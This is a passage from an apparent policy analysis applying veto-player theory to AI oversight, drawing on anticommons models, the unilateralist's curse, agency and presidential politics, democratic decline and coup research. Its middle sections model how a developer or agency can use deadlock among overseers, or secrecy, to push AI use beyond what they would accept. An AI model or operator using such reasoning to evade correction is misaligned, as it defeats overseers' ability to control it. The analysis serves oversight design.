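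| Approvals needed | Harmful projects passed, independent | Good projects passed, independent | Harmful projects passed, correlated | Good projects passed, correlated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any one of five | 97% | Over 99.9% | 79% | 96% |
| Two | 81% | Over 99.9% | 69% | 96% |
| Three | 50% | 99% | 50% | 96% |
| Four | 19% | 92% | 31% | 91% |
| All five | 3% | 59% | 21% | 71% |

Correlation makes every rule behave more like a single reviewer. Requiring many approvals in series therefore gives less protection, and seven times as many harmful projects now get past all five reviewers. Recruiting more reviewers would barely help, since on these assumptions the share of harmful projects approved could never fall below 19.5%. If good and harmful projects are equally common, unanimous approval by independent reviewers does better than a blanket ban unless a harmful project does more than 19 times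 as much harm as a good one does good. Correlation lowers that threshold to a little over three times.

When hosts operate in parallel, so that a project needs only one to accept it, correlated refusals make them harder to bypass. If the hosts agree on which customers are unacceptable, the share of harmful projects that find a willing host falls from 97% to 79%.

None of these experiments involved deciding whether to build or deploy an AI system, so 0.39 is only a placeholder. Governments with rival interests may well disagree with each other more than AI models disagree about the meaning of a sentence. But a system that looks safe on the standard tests will probably look safe to everyone who relies on those tests.

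### The price of many consents

Needing everyone's consent can stop good projects even when nobody makes a mistake, because each approver may charge for agreeing. The legal scholar Michael Heller used the term anticommons for a resource that is wasted this way, going underused because too many people can block access to it. It is the reverse of a commons, such as open pasture, which is overused because nobody can keep others out. The standard example, from Heller's *The Tragedy of the Anticommons* (1998), is Moscow after communism, where shops stood empty while traders sold from kiosks in the street. Anyone who wanted a shop needed permission from several separate holders of rights over it.

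Sawers (2010), in *Reevaluating the Evidence for Anticommons in Transition Russia*, disputes the Moscow example. Kiosks need less investment than shops, which matters when credit is scarce, and taxes, corruption and organised crime discouraged traders from expanding. Retail is informal in other poor countries for the same reasons. The Moscow example is therefore weak evidence that multiple vetoes cause underuse, though the argument does not depend on it.

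Buchanan and Yoon (2000), in *Symmetric Tragedies*, supplied the mathematics, using a village car park. One person sells green permits and another sells red ones, and drivers need both. Let demand be Q = 1 − P, where P is the total price of all the permits a driver needs and Q is the amount of use. With n permit sellers, seller i chooses its own price pᵢ to maximise its income:

pᵢ(1 − P)

Taking the other sellers' prices as given, the seller does best where 1 − P − pᵢ = 0, so every seller charges 1 − P. The total price is then n(1 − P), which must equal P. Solving gives:

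P = n/(n + 1) and Q = 1/(n + 1)

A single owner would charge 1/2, and half of the potential use would take place. With two sellers, use falls to 1/3, and with five it falls to 1/6. The sellers also earn less. Five of them make 5/36 between them, a little over half of the 1/4 a single owner would make, because each raises its price without counting the income the others lose when drivers stay away.

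If five people could each let cars in without asking the others, they would make the opposite mistake and fill the car park to 5/6, well above the best level of 1/2. The crowding would reduce their joint income to the same 5/36. In this example, requiring permission from all five people loses as much income as requiring it from any one of them.

For AI, n should count only the suppliers that pass the substitution test. Five competing hosts cannot each add a toll, because customers would go to the cheapest. The formula fits the supply chain only loosely, because chips pass from one company to the next, whereas drivers deal with every permit seller directly. Companies can also often avoid the problem with a joint contract, since they all gain by agreeing on one lower price. Buchanan and Yoon assume such deals are impractical.

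Tolls select projects by how much somebody will pay rather than by how safe they are. With five sellers, output falls to 1/6, and only uses worth more than 5/6 to the user survive. A reader who fears powerful AI may not mind the lower output, but a hospital might drop out while a government that wanted to spy on its opponents paid the tolls.

Regulators do not usually sell permits, so Buchanan and Yoon apply the model to them only in part. They mention an entrepreneur in Sardinia who wanted to build a resort and needed permits from several bodies, including the tourist board and the wildlife agency. Such officials may not want money, and the law may let them refuse only for a good reason. Some, such as the "genuine zealot", will not give way for any compensation. Such an official blocks rich and poor applicants alike, which is an advantage if the worry is that money can buy consent, but it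 also means that nobody can pay to overturn a mistaken refusal.

### One reckless actor or one mistaken blocker

The main argument for requiring wider consent is the unilateralist's curse. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, consider several people who could each take a step that affects everybody, such as publishing dangerous research. All of them want what is best for everyone, but each estimates the step's value with some error. If any one of them can act alone, the most optimistic person decides for the group. For example, many people could have introduced wild rabbits to Australia in 1859. Thomas Austin, a landowner who thought a few would do little harm, released some, and rabbits became the country's most hated pest.

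In the model, each person estimates a step's true value with a random error from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, and acts if the estimate is above zero. If the true value is −1, one person alone would wrongly go ahead 16% of the time. The chance that at least one person does so is about 50% with four people and 58% with five, even though nobody in the model is selfish or biased. The curse is strongest for mildly harmful steps, because few people would mistake a disaster for a benefit. At a true value of −3, the chance that at least one of five people goes ahead is less than 1%.

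The argument applies well to publishing a model's weights. If several developers have similar models and only one thinks publication is worth the risk, that developer's weights still become public.

By the same arithmetic, a group can reject good proposals too often when any one member can block them. Suppose a proposal's true value is +1 and all five members must agree. Each would wrongly refuse 16% of the time, so at least one would block it 58% of the time. Bostrom and colleagues give the example of the United Nations Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto a resolution. Some vetoes presumably serve national interests, but others may come from an honest misjudgement of what a resolution would do.

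A majority vote of the same five people would be wrong only 3% of the time in either case, because each voter is usually right. The reviewers in the earlier example passed half of all harmful projects, so a majority vote among them would do no better than a single reviewer.

Where a vote is impractical, Bostrom and colleagues suggest that people who could act alone should demand stronger evidence before they do. If the true values of possible actions also follow a normal distribution, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, each of two people should act only on an estimate above 0.54, and each of four only on an estimate above 1. This agrees with Sah and Stiglitz's finding that approvers should be stricter when any one of them can let a proposal through. Likewise, someone with a veto should refuse only when a proposal looks clearly bad.

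History does not clearly favour deferring to the group, as Bostrom and colleagues admit. A good deal of progress came from mavericks whom their contemporaries opposed. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which showed how badly the Vietnam War was going, although most people with access to them would probably have voted against leaking them. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, an online reply, emphasises this admission. Bostrom and colleagues answer that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that earlier societies discouraged independent action so strongly that the curse may have been a useful counterweight. Their second point would not justify much restraint in a field that is still too deferential, but frontier AI, with several companies racing one another, does not look like such a field.

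It also matters who votes. Bostrom and colleagues note that a vote among those able to take a step may leave out people who could have gained that ability but thought the step was a bad idea. This is a serious problem for AI because the companies that can build frontier systems are largely those that decided such systems were worth building. Most of them could be wrong, and the millions of people affected would have no say.

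As in the basic model, a lot depends on what happens by default. Sah and Stiglitz point out that letting projects go ahead unless every screener vetoes them is equivalent to letting any single screener approve them. If five overseers must all agree to shut down a harmful AI system, and each independently has a 50% chance of recognising the harm, they will shut it down about 3% of the time.

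## Why deadlock among overseers can free the operator

Overseers who must all agree before they can stop an AI system may fail to stop it because some of them misjudge it, or because they want different things even when they all understand it perfectly. An operator that knows what the overseers want can work out in advance how far it can go before they would all agree to restrain it.

How much deadlock among overseers helps the operator depends on the rule. Under prior consent, the operator needs approval before it acts. Under later correction, the operator acts first, and the act stands until the overseers agree to change it.

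### Adding an overseer

Suppose the operator wants 8 on the earlier line from 0 (no use of a model) to 10 (unrestricted use). Two overseers have ideal points at 2 and 5, and both must agree to any correction.

If the operator goes straight to 8, both overseers would prefer anything between 2 and 8, so they can easily agree on a correction. If the overseer at 2 drafts it, the operator could end up at just over 2. Only outcomes in the unanimity core, from 2 to 5, are safe from reversal, so the operator does best to stop at 5.

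Suppose a reform adds a third overseer, at 9, who must also agree to any correction. The safe range becomes 2 to 9. The operator can go to 8, where it wanted to be, and stay there, because the new overseer will refuse to bring it down. The reform has weakened oversight, though the people behind it may well have wanted to tighten it.

Adding an overseer does no harm if the operator needs prior consent. Suppose the model stays unused, at 0, until every overseer approves a proposal from the operator. The overseer at 2 will accept anything below 4, because it is closer to 2 than 0 is, so the operator proposes just under 4. An overseer at 9 would accept that too, so adding one changes nothing. No additional overseer could raise the figure, because the overseer at 2 must still approve.

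| Overseers' ideal points | Operator gets under later correction | Operator gets under prior consent, starting from 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 8 |
| 2 and 5 | 5 | Just under 4 |
| 2, 5 and 9 | 8 | Just under 4 |
| 1, 2, 5 and 9 | 8 | Just under 2 |

If the operator needs every overseer's consent before it acts, the strictest overseer sets the limit. If the operator can act first and the overseers must all agree to correct it, the most permissive one does. Adding a veto player can therefore only restrain the operator in the first case and only protect it in the second.

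Later correction can, however, restrain the operator more than prior consent does. A single overseer that prefers 5 holds the operator to 5, because it can choose the outcome after the operator has moved. Under prior consent, the same overseer faces a take-it-or-leave-it offer of 8, which it prefers to no use at all. Later correction becomes weak when overseers who disagree have to carry it out together.

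Either of two changes to the rule would remove the advantage that the overseer at 9 gives the operator. If any two of the three overseers could make a correction, the overseers at 2 and 5 would bring the operator back from 8, and only 5 would be safe from correction. If any one overseer could cancel the act and return to 0, the overseer at 2 would cancel anything above 4. The operator would then stay just under 4, as it would under prior consent, although an act might run for some time before an overseer cancelled it.

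### Agencies and courts

The argument comes from a dispute among political scientists over whether American government agencies were controlled by the president, by Congress or largely by themselves. Hammond and Knott (1996), in *Who Controls the Bureaucracy?*, put the president and Congress into one model, in which an agency can safely choose any policy that the politicians cannot agree to overturn. An agency's freedom therefore depends on how much the politicians disagree, and it can change greatly from one decade to the next.

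Caughey, Chatfield and Cohon write in *Defining, Mapping, and Measuring Bureaucratic Autonomy* that models in this tradition usually measure an agency's autonomy by the size of its "zone of acceptance", the set of policies that politicians will not or cannot overturn. In the example above, the overseer at 9 widens the zone from 3 steps to 7. But a larger zone does not always help the operator. An overseer at 0 would widen the original zone from 3 steps to 5, yet an operator that wants 8 would gain nothing from it.

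Caughey and colleagues also point out that an agency nobody ever overrules might be completely free or completely obedient. In the example, neither the operator that stops at 5 for fear of correction nor the one that stays safely at 8 is ever corrected. So if no government has ever corrected a particular AI developer, that is weak evidence about whether any government could.

Tsebelis applies the same reasoning to courts that interpret ordinary laws. He thinks the US Supreme Court could decide questions such as school desegregation because politicians were too divided to overrule it. The European Court of Justice likewise drove European integration while member states needed unanimity to legislate, and its role shrank after they adopted qualified majority voting in the mid-1980s. (A court that interprets the constitution is different, because ordinary legislation cannot overrule it. Tsebelis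 would often count such a court as another veto player.)

The voting rule can greatly affect how easily politicians could overrule others. In *The European Convention and the Rome and Brussels IGCs*, Tsebelis (2005) calculated the share of possible coalitions among 25 EU member states that had enough votes to pass a law. The share was 3.6% under the Treaty of Nice. A draft constitution would have raised it to 22.5%, and the compromise that governments adopted in 2004 gave about 10%. Tsebelis expected judges and officials to have a smaller role if agreement became easier. The calculation treats every coalition as equally likely, which he accepts is unrealistic, so it measures how demanding a rule is, not how often states would agree.

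The political scientist Terry Moe drew nearly the opposite conclusion about agencies. He argued that politicians who share power write very detailed laws because they do not trust one another to control the agency later. As a result, he said, American agencies have less freedom than British ones. Tsebelis replies that divided politicians would like to restrict an agency but can do so only as far as they agree when they write the law. Both could be right at different times. Overseers of AI who agree now but expect to disagree later have a good reason to write detailed limits early.

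### Presidents who act first

*Unilateral Action and Presidential Power* (Moe and Howell, 1999) applies similar reasoning to American presidents, who can change policy through executive orders and other directives without asking Congress. Its examples include the Louisiana Purchase and the desegregation of the armed forces.

In an example of their spatial model, the president wants policy at 8, the middle member of Congress wants 3, and current policy is at 0. Congress needs a two-thirds majority to override a veto, and the member whose vote would decide an override wants 5. If only Congress can start a change, it passes 3, and the president signs because the president prefers 3 to 0. If the president can act first, the president moves policy to 5. Most members would like to bring it back to 3, but the president would veto the bill and the member who wants 5 would uphold the veto. The president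 can't go further than 5, because two-thirds of Congress would then vote for a reversal.

Moe and Howell think the model understates the president's advantage. A bill to reverse an order must get through committees and both chambers, while the president needs to stop it at only one point. Congress had overridden only about 7% of vetoes. Members also care mainly about their own voters, so few will work hard to defend the powers of Congress as a whole. A member who likes what an order does will probably support it even if it takes power from Congress. Moe and Howell conclude that on most issues Congress will do nothing.

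Events can overcome this tendency. Devins, a legal scholar, describes how Congress acted together to check the presidency after Vietnam and Watergate. *Defeat is an orphan*, a study of the use of military force, finds that presidents acting alone nearly always had informal support in Congress, so presidents may also hold back when they expect Congress to object.

A more basic objection is that members of Congress who know the president will act if they do not could pass a law first. Foster (2019), in *Intra Party Competition and Presidential Unilateral Action*, points out that they should be at least as happy to enact the policy the president would choose as to let the president impose it. The JOP Blog's *Why doesn't Congress preempt the president's unilateral policies?* adds that members who dislike risk should strictly prefer to legislate. Congress sometimes does legislate first. In 1942,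 Franklin Roosevelt threatened to control farm prices on his own authority, and Congress passed the law he wanted (*Anticipating unilateralism*, 2020).

Deadlock alone therefore does not explain why overseers stay silent. Some may prefer to let somebody else decide and take the blame, which Moe and Howell also list among the reasons Congress hands power to presidents. But in the example, the overseers would barely change the result by deciding for themselves. The three at 2, 5 and 9 could pass a law before the operator moves, but the one at 9 would have no reason to accept much less than 8.

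### A developer using its own model

The theory fits AI developers best when they use a model internally before releasing it. The report *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) finds that companies already do this, sometimes for a long time, and may eventually keep their best systems entirely to themselves. Internal versions often have fewer safeguards and more access. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) reports that some can run code on company servers or launch training runs.

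Kwon and Casper examined the main American and European rules on frontier AI as they stood in January 2026. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both require large developers to send regulators a confidential quarterly summary of the risks from internal use. Developers must also review their risk assessments before using a model "extensively" inside the company, but neither law defines that word. The proposed federal Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act would forbid some deployments, but under its definition a system is deployed only once it leaves the developer's custody. The EU's AI Act probably covers internal use, though nobody has tested this, and it requires the most detailed reports only when a model goes on the market.

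Under these rules, the developer mostly assesses and reports on itself. It generally does not need an official's approval before using a model internally, so it operates under later correction. If the correction requires a new federal law, the House, the Senate and normally the president must agree to it. Any one of them might see the leading developer as a national asset and block the correction, as the overseer at 9 does.

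The FRONTIER Act, a bill that was still before House committees in September 2026, would partly avoid this problem. According to a summary by PolicyRisk, it would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend the internal use of a model when there is an imminent catastrophic risk. One official could then act without waiting for Congress. But provisional orders could lapse after about 45 days, and final orders would generally last no more than 90 days unless renewed. Once an order ran out, the developer could resume using the model. Much would also depend on who was secretary, since one who sympathised with the operator would not restrain it.

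### An agency that already has access

An executive agency can be the operator too. Suppose a defence ministry has a working copy of a model's weights and, needing no new approval, uses it for something that most legislators oppose. In the American system, Congress could pass a law against the use, but the president, who directs the agency, could veto it. If the two chambers are at 2 and 5 and the president is at 8, the agency can stay at 8 unless two-thirds of each chamber vote to override the veto.

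A developer that gives an agency a model's weights, instead of supplying the model over the internet, can no longer cut off the agency's access. The agency then has one fewer overseer that can act alone.

### What could still stop the operator

Budgets are the biggest exception. Moe and Howell call Congress's control of spending its "trump card", because a president who needs new money must get Congress to act, so deadlock hurts the president. A budget works like prior consent that must be renewed each year. In practice the control is looser, since presidents can start a programme with money they already have, and Congress often funds individual items inside very large spending bills.

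Investors and suppliers can refuse support before each new frontier training run, but a developer or agency could probably run a finished AI model on a small scale out of its existing budget. The financial check is therefore weakest once the operator has the capability that worries people.

A court can also act without the agreement of other overseers, and nine justices can coordinate more easily than hundreds of legislators. Moe and Howell nonetheless expect the Supreme Court to side with presidents most of the time, because presidents choose the justices and the Court relies on the executive branch to enforce its decisions. The Court can also avoid a confrontation by declining to decide, or by finding support for the president's action in the huge body of existing law.

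These reasons apply to an agency using AI under the president's direction, but less to a private developer, since the government can enforce a judgment against a company if it wants to. And if a court orders a developer to stop, deadlock helps keep the order in force, because politicians who could not agree to restrain the developer may also be unable to agree on a law that releases it.

However, someone has to bring the case first, and they may not know they have grounds for one. In the example, the overseers could see what the operator was doing. If overseers at 2 and 5 believe that an operator at 8 is at 5, they will do nothing, even though they would readily agree on a correction if they knew its true position. Kwon and Casper describe a circular problem for regulators, who may need to know how capable an internal system is before they have the authority to ask about it. New York's law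 makes large developers register, which identifies them to the state but does not show what they are running.

Secrecy also changes how far an operator will risk going. The operator's loss is its distance from 8. If it stops at 5, it loses 3 for certain. If it goes to 8, it loses nothing when nobody notices, and nearly 6 when the overseers find out and bring it down to just over 2. Going to 8 therefore has the smaller expected loss whenever the chance of discovery is below about half. If the overseers would only bring it back to 5, the operator does no worse by going to 8 than by stopping at 5, however likely discovery is. Later correction deters an operator only if overreaching leaves it worse off than restraint would have, so overseers need to impose penalties as well as reversals.

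Better information would help with this. DiMolfetta (2026), in *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*, reports on a plan from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation to make companies disclose how they use AI to develop new models. Nuclear regulation goes further by stationing government inspectors at the plants. But even if everyone could see that the operator is at 8, the overseer at 9 would still have no reason to bring it down.

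Prior consent has an advantage when information is scarce, because the operator must make a case before it may begin. But the operator could still go ahead in secret, so prior consent also needs inspectors or some other way to detect unapproved acts.

The argument for requiring consent beforehand is strongest when nobody can undo the act. Once a developer has published a model's weights, even a single overseer with full power of correction is too late. Internal use can also become irreversible, though more gradually. Kwon and Casper note that companies use their current models to help build the next ones, so an order to switch off today's model would leave its successor in place. Overseers can punish the developer afterwards, and the threat of punishment may deter it, but they cannot restore the earlier situation.

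Many uses of AI are easy to undo, such as a customer-service system that a company can switch off within hours. Correcting these uses afterwards avoids the delays and mistaken refusals of requiring many approvals in advance, and it can work well if one overseer, or a simple majority, has the power to act.

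## Statistical studies of states

States have recorded their laws, coups and changes of regime for long enough that political scientists can test parts of veto-player theory statistically. They have tested whether veto players restrain the people in power, and what happens when veto players disagree and nothing can pass.

### Whether veto players slow reform

In *Veto Players and Law Production in Parliamentary Democracies* (1999), Tsebelis counted significant laws and decrees on working time and working conditions in 15 West European countries from 1981 to 1991. As his theory predicts, governments produced fewer when their parties were ideologically further apart. They produced more if they lasted longer or differed more from the previous government.

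There were only 75 such laws, or five per country. Tsebelis also looked at different types of government separately, and could distinguish the effect of distance from chance only in minimal winning coalitions, which lose their majority if any party leaves.

In *Veto player theory and reform making in Western Europe*, Angelova, Bäck and colleagues (2017) ran a much larger test, covering about 5,600 reforms in 13 countries over roughly 20 years. Their assistants read more than 1,000 country reports by the Economist Intelligence Unit, a business research group, and recorded each concrete change in social, labour, economic or tax policy. The statistical model compared each country with itself over time, so lasting features such as a powerful upper house could not distort the result.

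Across all governments, the distance between the most extreme coalition parties had no measurable effect on the number of reforms. Among minimal winning coalitions, however, very divided ones made 5.6 fewer reforms a year than very united ones, about 32% of the average of 17.7.

The difference between types of government makes sense. An oversized coalition has at least one party more than it needs for a majority, so the other partners can outvote that party. A minority government needs opposition votes, so some of its real veto players are outside the government. The same pattern appears in both datasets, but they share some countries and years, so they are not fully independent.

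Even in minimal winning coalitions, disagreement slowed reform but did not stop it. The model predicts about 21 reforms a year for the most united coalitions and 14 for the most divided. A recession raised the number by about a quarter, so an urgent problem can offset much of the effect of disagreement. But Angelova and colleagues counted every measure equally, whereas Tsebelis's theory is about how far policy can move. A divided coalition might pass many small reforms while avoiding large ones.

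Other tests of the theory on lawmaking have had mixed results. *Constraining Ministerial Power* (Becher 2009) found that veto players limited ministers' ability to change labour market policy to suit their parties in 20 industrial democracies from 1973 to 2000. Boockmann found no support for the theory in 17 democracies' decisions on ratifying 52 international labour conventions, and a study of Irish bills from 1949 to 2000 found only a marginal effect. Results for budgets are more favourable to the theory. Tsebelis and Chang found that budgets in 19 rich countries changed less when veto players were further apart.

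### Vetoes that make promises believable

A government that cannot easily change its policies will also find it harder to break its promises. Economists often value this reliability more than the ability to reform, because a company will hesitate to build a power station if the next government can seize it.

Witold Henisz, a management scholar, built an index of political constraints that scores a country higher if more independent branches of government can veto a change and if different parties control those branches. Angelova and colleagues list his work among the studies in which veto players help explain investment and economic growth. Causation is hard to establish because countries with many checks on government often differ from others in wealth, legal systems and much else.

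Keefer and Stasavage (2003), in *The Limits of Delegation*, applied the idea to central banks. A law making the bank independent does little to protect it if one party can repeal the law. They found that handing monetary policy to a central bank increased the policy's credibility more where there were several political veto players, especially if their preferences were far apart. Politicians in such countries were also less likely to replace the bank's governor. Lohmann's study of the German central bank, which Tsebelis cites, found that the bank became more independent when opposing parties controlled the two houses of parliament.

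Both results fit the argument that disagreement among overseers gives an operator more freedom. Legislators intended this freedom here, because they wanted a bank that they could not easily pressure. They had also given it a fairly narrow job.

Stable policy can be bad policy, however. Treisman studied inflation in 87 countries over the 1970s and 1980s and found that federal states, which tend to have more veto players, kept their existing pattern, low in rich countries and high in developing ones. This suggests that several vetoes could make an AI developer's promise of restraint more believable, but only if the restraint is already in force.

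### Courts and legislatures when democracy declines

The closest statistical evidence on seizures of power comes from *How Democracies Prevail* (Boese, Edgell and colleagues, 2021), which studies autocratization, a substantial and sustained decline in democracy, from 1900 to 2019. A decline counts as an episode if the country loses at least 0.1 on a 0-to-1 index of electoral democracy.

Such declines were rare, beginning in 96 of 4,374 country-years at risk, or about 2%. But of the 84 episodes that had ended by 2019, all but 19 led to a breakdown of democracy.

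Boese and colleagues then estimated which conditions were associated with avoiding a decline and which with surviving one. They measured judicial constraints by how independent the courts were and whether the executive obeyed court rulings and the constitution. Strong judicial constraints were associated with both outcomes. The difference was small for avoiding a decline, because even countries with moderately strong courts seldom began to decline, and much clearer for surviving one.

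Legislative constraints, meaning oversight of the executive by the legislature and government agencies, had no statistically significant association with either outcome. One possible reason is that a leader's own party often controls the legislature. The legislature's veto would then be absorbed, in Tsebelis's sense, because its majority wants much the same thing as the leader.

In 1997 Mali's Constitutional Court annulled parliamentary elections marred by widespread irregularities and ordered a rerun. The country became more democratic over the following years, but the court could not stop soldiers from overthrowing the government in 2012.

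The finding on courts is encouraging, but it could partly reflect reverse causation. A leader who intends to take over may start by ignoring judges, which would lower the court score before the worst of the decline. Boese and colleagues use the previous year's score to reduce this problem, but a takeover can last many years, so a one-year lag may not be enough. They make no firm causal claims and warn that testing many explanations at once is risky with so few episodes.

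More recent figures from V-Dem, the research institute that compiles the democracy index, are at least as bleak. Of the 49 episodes since 1994 with a known outcome, democracy broke down in 41 and survived in 8. Boese and colleagues had counted 11 survivals since 1993, so some of the change must come from revised data or the different starting year.

V-Dem also notes that attempts to change the constitution in ways that undermine democracy are common, citing *Democracy in Trouble* (Williamson, Akor and Edgell, 2024). A leader who changes the constitution this way can remove veto players without persuading them. Unlike the large statistical studies, *Democracy in Trouble* pairs five democracies that survived a power grab by their own leaders with similar cases. Kaufman (2025) points out that there is still much less research on what protects democracies than on why they decline.

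### Rival armed forces

Some rulers try to prevent coups by creating presidential guards, militarised police or militias outside the regular military's chain of command. Political scientists call this counterbalancing. These forces are blockers because they can fight a coup, even though they have no legal veto over it.

De Bruin (2018), in *Preventing Coups d'état*, combined data on security forces across many countries with case studies of 16 coup attempts. Coup attempts were less likely to succeed against rulers who had counterbalanced the military with other security forces, but these rulers did not face fewer attempts. Creating a new force raised the odds of an attempt in the following year.

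De Bruin considered two explanations for the failures. Plotters might find it harder to coordinate several forces, or members of the rival forces might have their own reasons to resist. The cases mostly support the second. A new regime might well disband a force that the old ruler had set up as a check on the army, so its members had a lot to lose.

Her 2020 book extended the work to 110 countries over fifty years. According to The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing How to Prevent Coups d'État*, new militias and intelligence services were followed by a higher risk of a coup attempt, while new presidential guards and militarised police made no statistically significant difference. The case studies fit this only roughly, since soldiers overthrew Ghana's president even though he had created a presidential guard.

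The book also found that an armed rival to the military makes a coup attempt more likely to turn into a civil war. De Bruin compares two coups in the Dominican Republic, a bloodless one in 1963 and one in 1965 that led to civil war. An armed blocker that can stop a takeover may also make the attempt far more violent.

It is not certain that new forces provoke coups, because rulers who expect a coup are more likely to create such forces. De Bruin accepts that she cannot rule out this explanation. A reviewer for PRIO, a peace research institute in Oslo, was unimpressed by counterbalancing as a way to prevent coups and wanted to see whether the result on coup success would hold under other measures.

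*If You'll Be My Bodyguard* (Matthews 2025) examines 387 coup attempts between 1950 and 2017. Plotters were more likely to succeed if they captured the leader, and they were less likely to capture a leader who had a presidential guard independent of the military.

All this evidence concerns traditional coups. In *6+1 Questions* (2021), De Bruin says her book covers neither self-coups, in which a leader already in office seizes further power, nor countries with norms against coups as strong as those of the United States. A government using AI to escape oversight would be closer to a self-coup. A presidential guard might be little help then, since it answers to the president.

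### Deadlock and the survival of presidential democracies

Tsebelis expected deadlock to be dangerous for presidential democracies. In a parliamentary system, a government that cannot act can be replaced. A president usually serves a fixed term, so people who want to end a deadlock may look for a way round the constitution.

Cheibub (1999), in *Divided Government, Deadlock and the Survival of Presidents and Presidential Regimes*, tested this on every democracy with a presidential or mixed system from 1946 to 1996. Of 91 such regimes, 42 ended during the period, nearly all in dictatorship.

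Cheibub argues that divided government, in which the president's party lacks a majority, does not always produce deadlock. If the opposition has enough votes to override a veto, it can legislate without the president. In a legislature with one chamber, deadlock is possible only if:

100 − V ≤ P < M

Whether deadlock can occur depends on the percentage of seats the president's party holds and the percentages needed to pass a law and to override a veto. If an override requires the usual two-thirds, deadlock can occur when the president's party holds between a third and half of the seats. These conditions, or their equivalents for two-chamber legislatures, existed about a quarter of the time in presidential regimes.

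The conditions for deadlock did not make regimes more likely to collapse. Each year, about one regime in 28 ended when those conditions were present, and one in 23 when they were absent. The difference was not statistically significant, even after Cheibub took account of income, electoral systems and the number of parties.

Cheibub, Przeworski and Saiegh (2004) studied almost all democracies from 1946 to 1999 in *Government Coalitions and Legislative Success Under Presidentialism and Parliamentarism*. They found that presidents without a majority formed coalitions more than half of the time, and that minority governments were no less successful at passing laws. Many of the deadlocks one would expect from seat counts therefore never happen, because politicians bargain to avoid them.

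In *Presidentialism, Parliamentarism, and Democracy*, Cheibub puts the annual risk of collapse between 1946 and 2002 at 4.2% for presidential democracies and 1.7% for parliamentary ones. He argues that presidential institutions do not explain the gap, and looks for the cause in the circumstances of the countries that have them.

Cheibub's test is good evidence against the claim that deadlock regularly destroys democracies. But he measured whether deadlock was possible, without checking whether important laws had stalled. A democracy can also survive formally while its president governs by decree, so its survival does not show that the legislature still restrains the president.

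In *Power without Persuasion*, Howell (2003) counted significant executive orders since the Second World War to test whether American presidents act alone more often when Congress is weak. Presidents issued more of them when the majority party in Congress was small and divided, but fewer when the opposing party controlled Congress. So deadlock seemed to free the president when it came from disorganisation inside Congress, but opposition control was more of a restraint. However, the number of orders does not show how much each one changed.

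### The number of blockers and the kind

Little in this evidence suggests that adding blockers of any sort makes power safer. In Cheibub's figures, the survival of presidential democracies varied irregularly with the number of political parties. Those with more than five effective parties (a count that gives larger parties more weight) could expect to last 95 years, compared with 21 years for those with fewer. But the risk was highest between 3.5 and five parties, so going from two parties to four was associated with a higher risk.

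Cheibub suggests that the trouble comes from three parties of roughly equal strength. Any two can make a deal, but the third can always break it up with a better offer. He offers this only as a plausible reading of limited data. Agreements among three AI overseers who decide by majority vote might be unstable for the same reason, with each new coalition undoing what the last one agreed.

The evidence for particular kinds of blocker is stronger. Courts, unlike legislatures, are associated with democratic survival, and coalition parties slow reform when their partners need their votes. Ganghof and Eppner argue that institutions with equal formal veto power differ systematically in how far they constrain lawmaking.

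The two factors also affect each other. Alivizatos found that judges were most active in countries with many veto players, which fits Tsebelis's argument that divided politicians cannot easily overrule a court. If courts do protect democracy, deadlock among politicians might sometimes help by leaving judges free to enforce limits on the executive, though this would do little good if the executive ignored their rulings.

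### How far the results apply to AI companies

The finding on coalition parties probably applies best to AI companies. A developer that rents from three cloud companies but needs only two is like an oversized coalition, so an objection from any one cloud company should not slow it much.

Even an essential supplier restrains a developer less than a court or an upper house restrains a government, because the developer can pay for the supplier's consent. None of the studies of states measures how well a veto works when its holder can be paid to give it up, so their estimates probably overstate the effect of corporate blockers.

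In De Bruin's explanation for failed coups, rival forces resisted because they expected to lose their positions if the coup succeeded. A chip maker or cloud host, by contrast, might expect to gain from a customer's rise to power, so it may not want to refuse service even if it can. Resistance also depended on soldiers deciding to fight, and a ruler who replaced them with AI systems would remove that check unless the systems could refuse orders.

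Angelova and colleagues estimated each country's status quo from its governments' positions over the previous four years. That is reasonable for pensions or labour law, but AI systems can change a great deal in four years even if the rules on them do not. A coalition that passes a third fewer reforms will still address most problems eventually, but AI overseers slowed to the same extent might finish a rule after the system it was meant for has been replaced.

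There are also too few AI companies to repeat these tests. Boese and colleagues had 84 completed episodes from 120 years and still worried that the sample was small. Only a handful of companies have trained frontier models, and several share a chip supplier, cloud hosts and a government, so their histories are not independent. For now, researchers have to compare individual cases, looking at who refused, what they lost by refusing and whether the system went ahead anyway.

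## Laboratory experiments on vetoes and unanimous consent

Experimenters can give some groups a veto and withhold it from others while keeping everything else the same, which nobody can do with states or AI companies. In most of these experiments, a small committee of students divides a sum of money. One member proposes a split and the committee votes. If the proposal fails, the sum usually shrinks and a member makes another proposal.

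### One member with a veto

*Veto power in committees* (Kagel, Sung and Winter, 2010) compared three-member committees with and without a veto member. According to Sung's *Dissertation abstract*, a failed proposal cost some committees 50% of the money and others 5%.

The experiment tested a theory from Winter (1996), in *Voting and Vetoing*. If a proposal needs the veto member and one other, the two ordinary members can replace each other, so each must settle for little or be left out. In a standard version of the game, each member is equally likely to propose, and a fraction δ of the money survives each failed vote. The veto member's expected share v and each ordinary member's expected share w then satisfy:

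v = (1 − δw)/3 + 2δv/3 and v + 2w = 1

A third of the time the veto member proposes, and offers one other member δw, which is what that member could expect from waiting. Otherwise an ordinary member proposes and has to offer the veto member δv. Solving gives:

v = (2 − δ)/(6 − 5δ)

The veto member should therefore expect 43% of the money when a failed vote reduces it by half, and 84% when a failed vote reduces it by 5%. Without a veto, each member would expect a third.

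Committees with a veto member took longer to agree, although the theory predicts no delay. According to the survey *Legislative Bargaining Experiments* (2020), the extra delay was greatest when waiting reduced payoffs only slightly, and it arose mostly because members without a veto failed to get their proposals passed immediately. Veto members who made the proposal kept significantly more than proposers in committees without a veto member, but less than the theory predicts. In a further treatment that separated the veto from the right to propose, the veto mattered more.

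Everyone in these committees lost equally from delay. A developer racing its rivals would probably lose more from a delay than a sole supplier such as ASML, which should further strengthen the supplier's bargaining position.

### When the last agreement becomes the default

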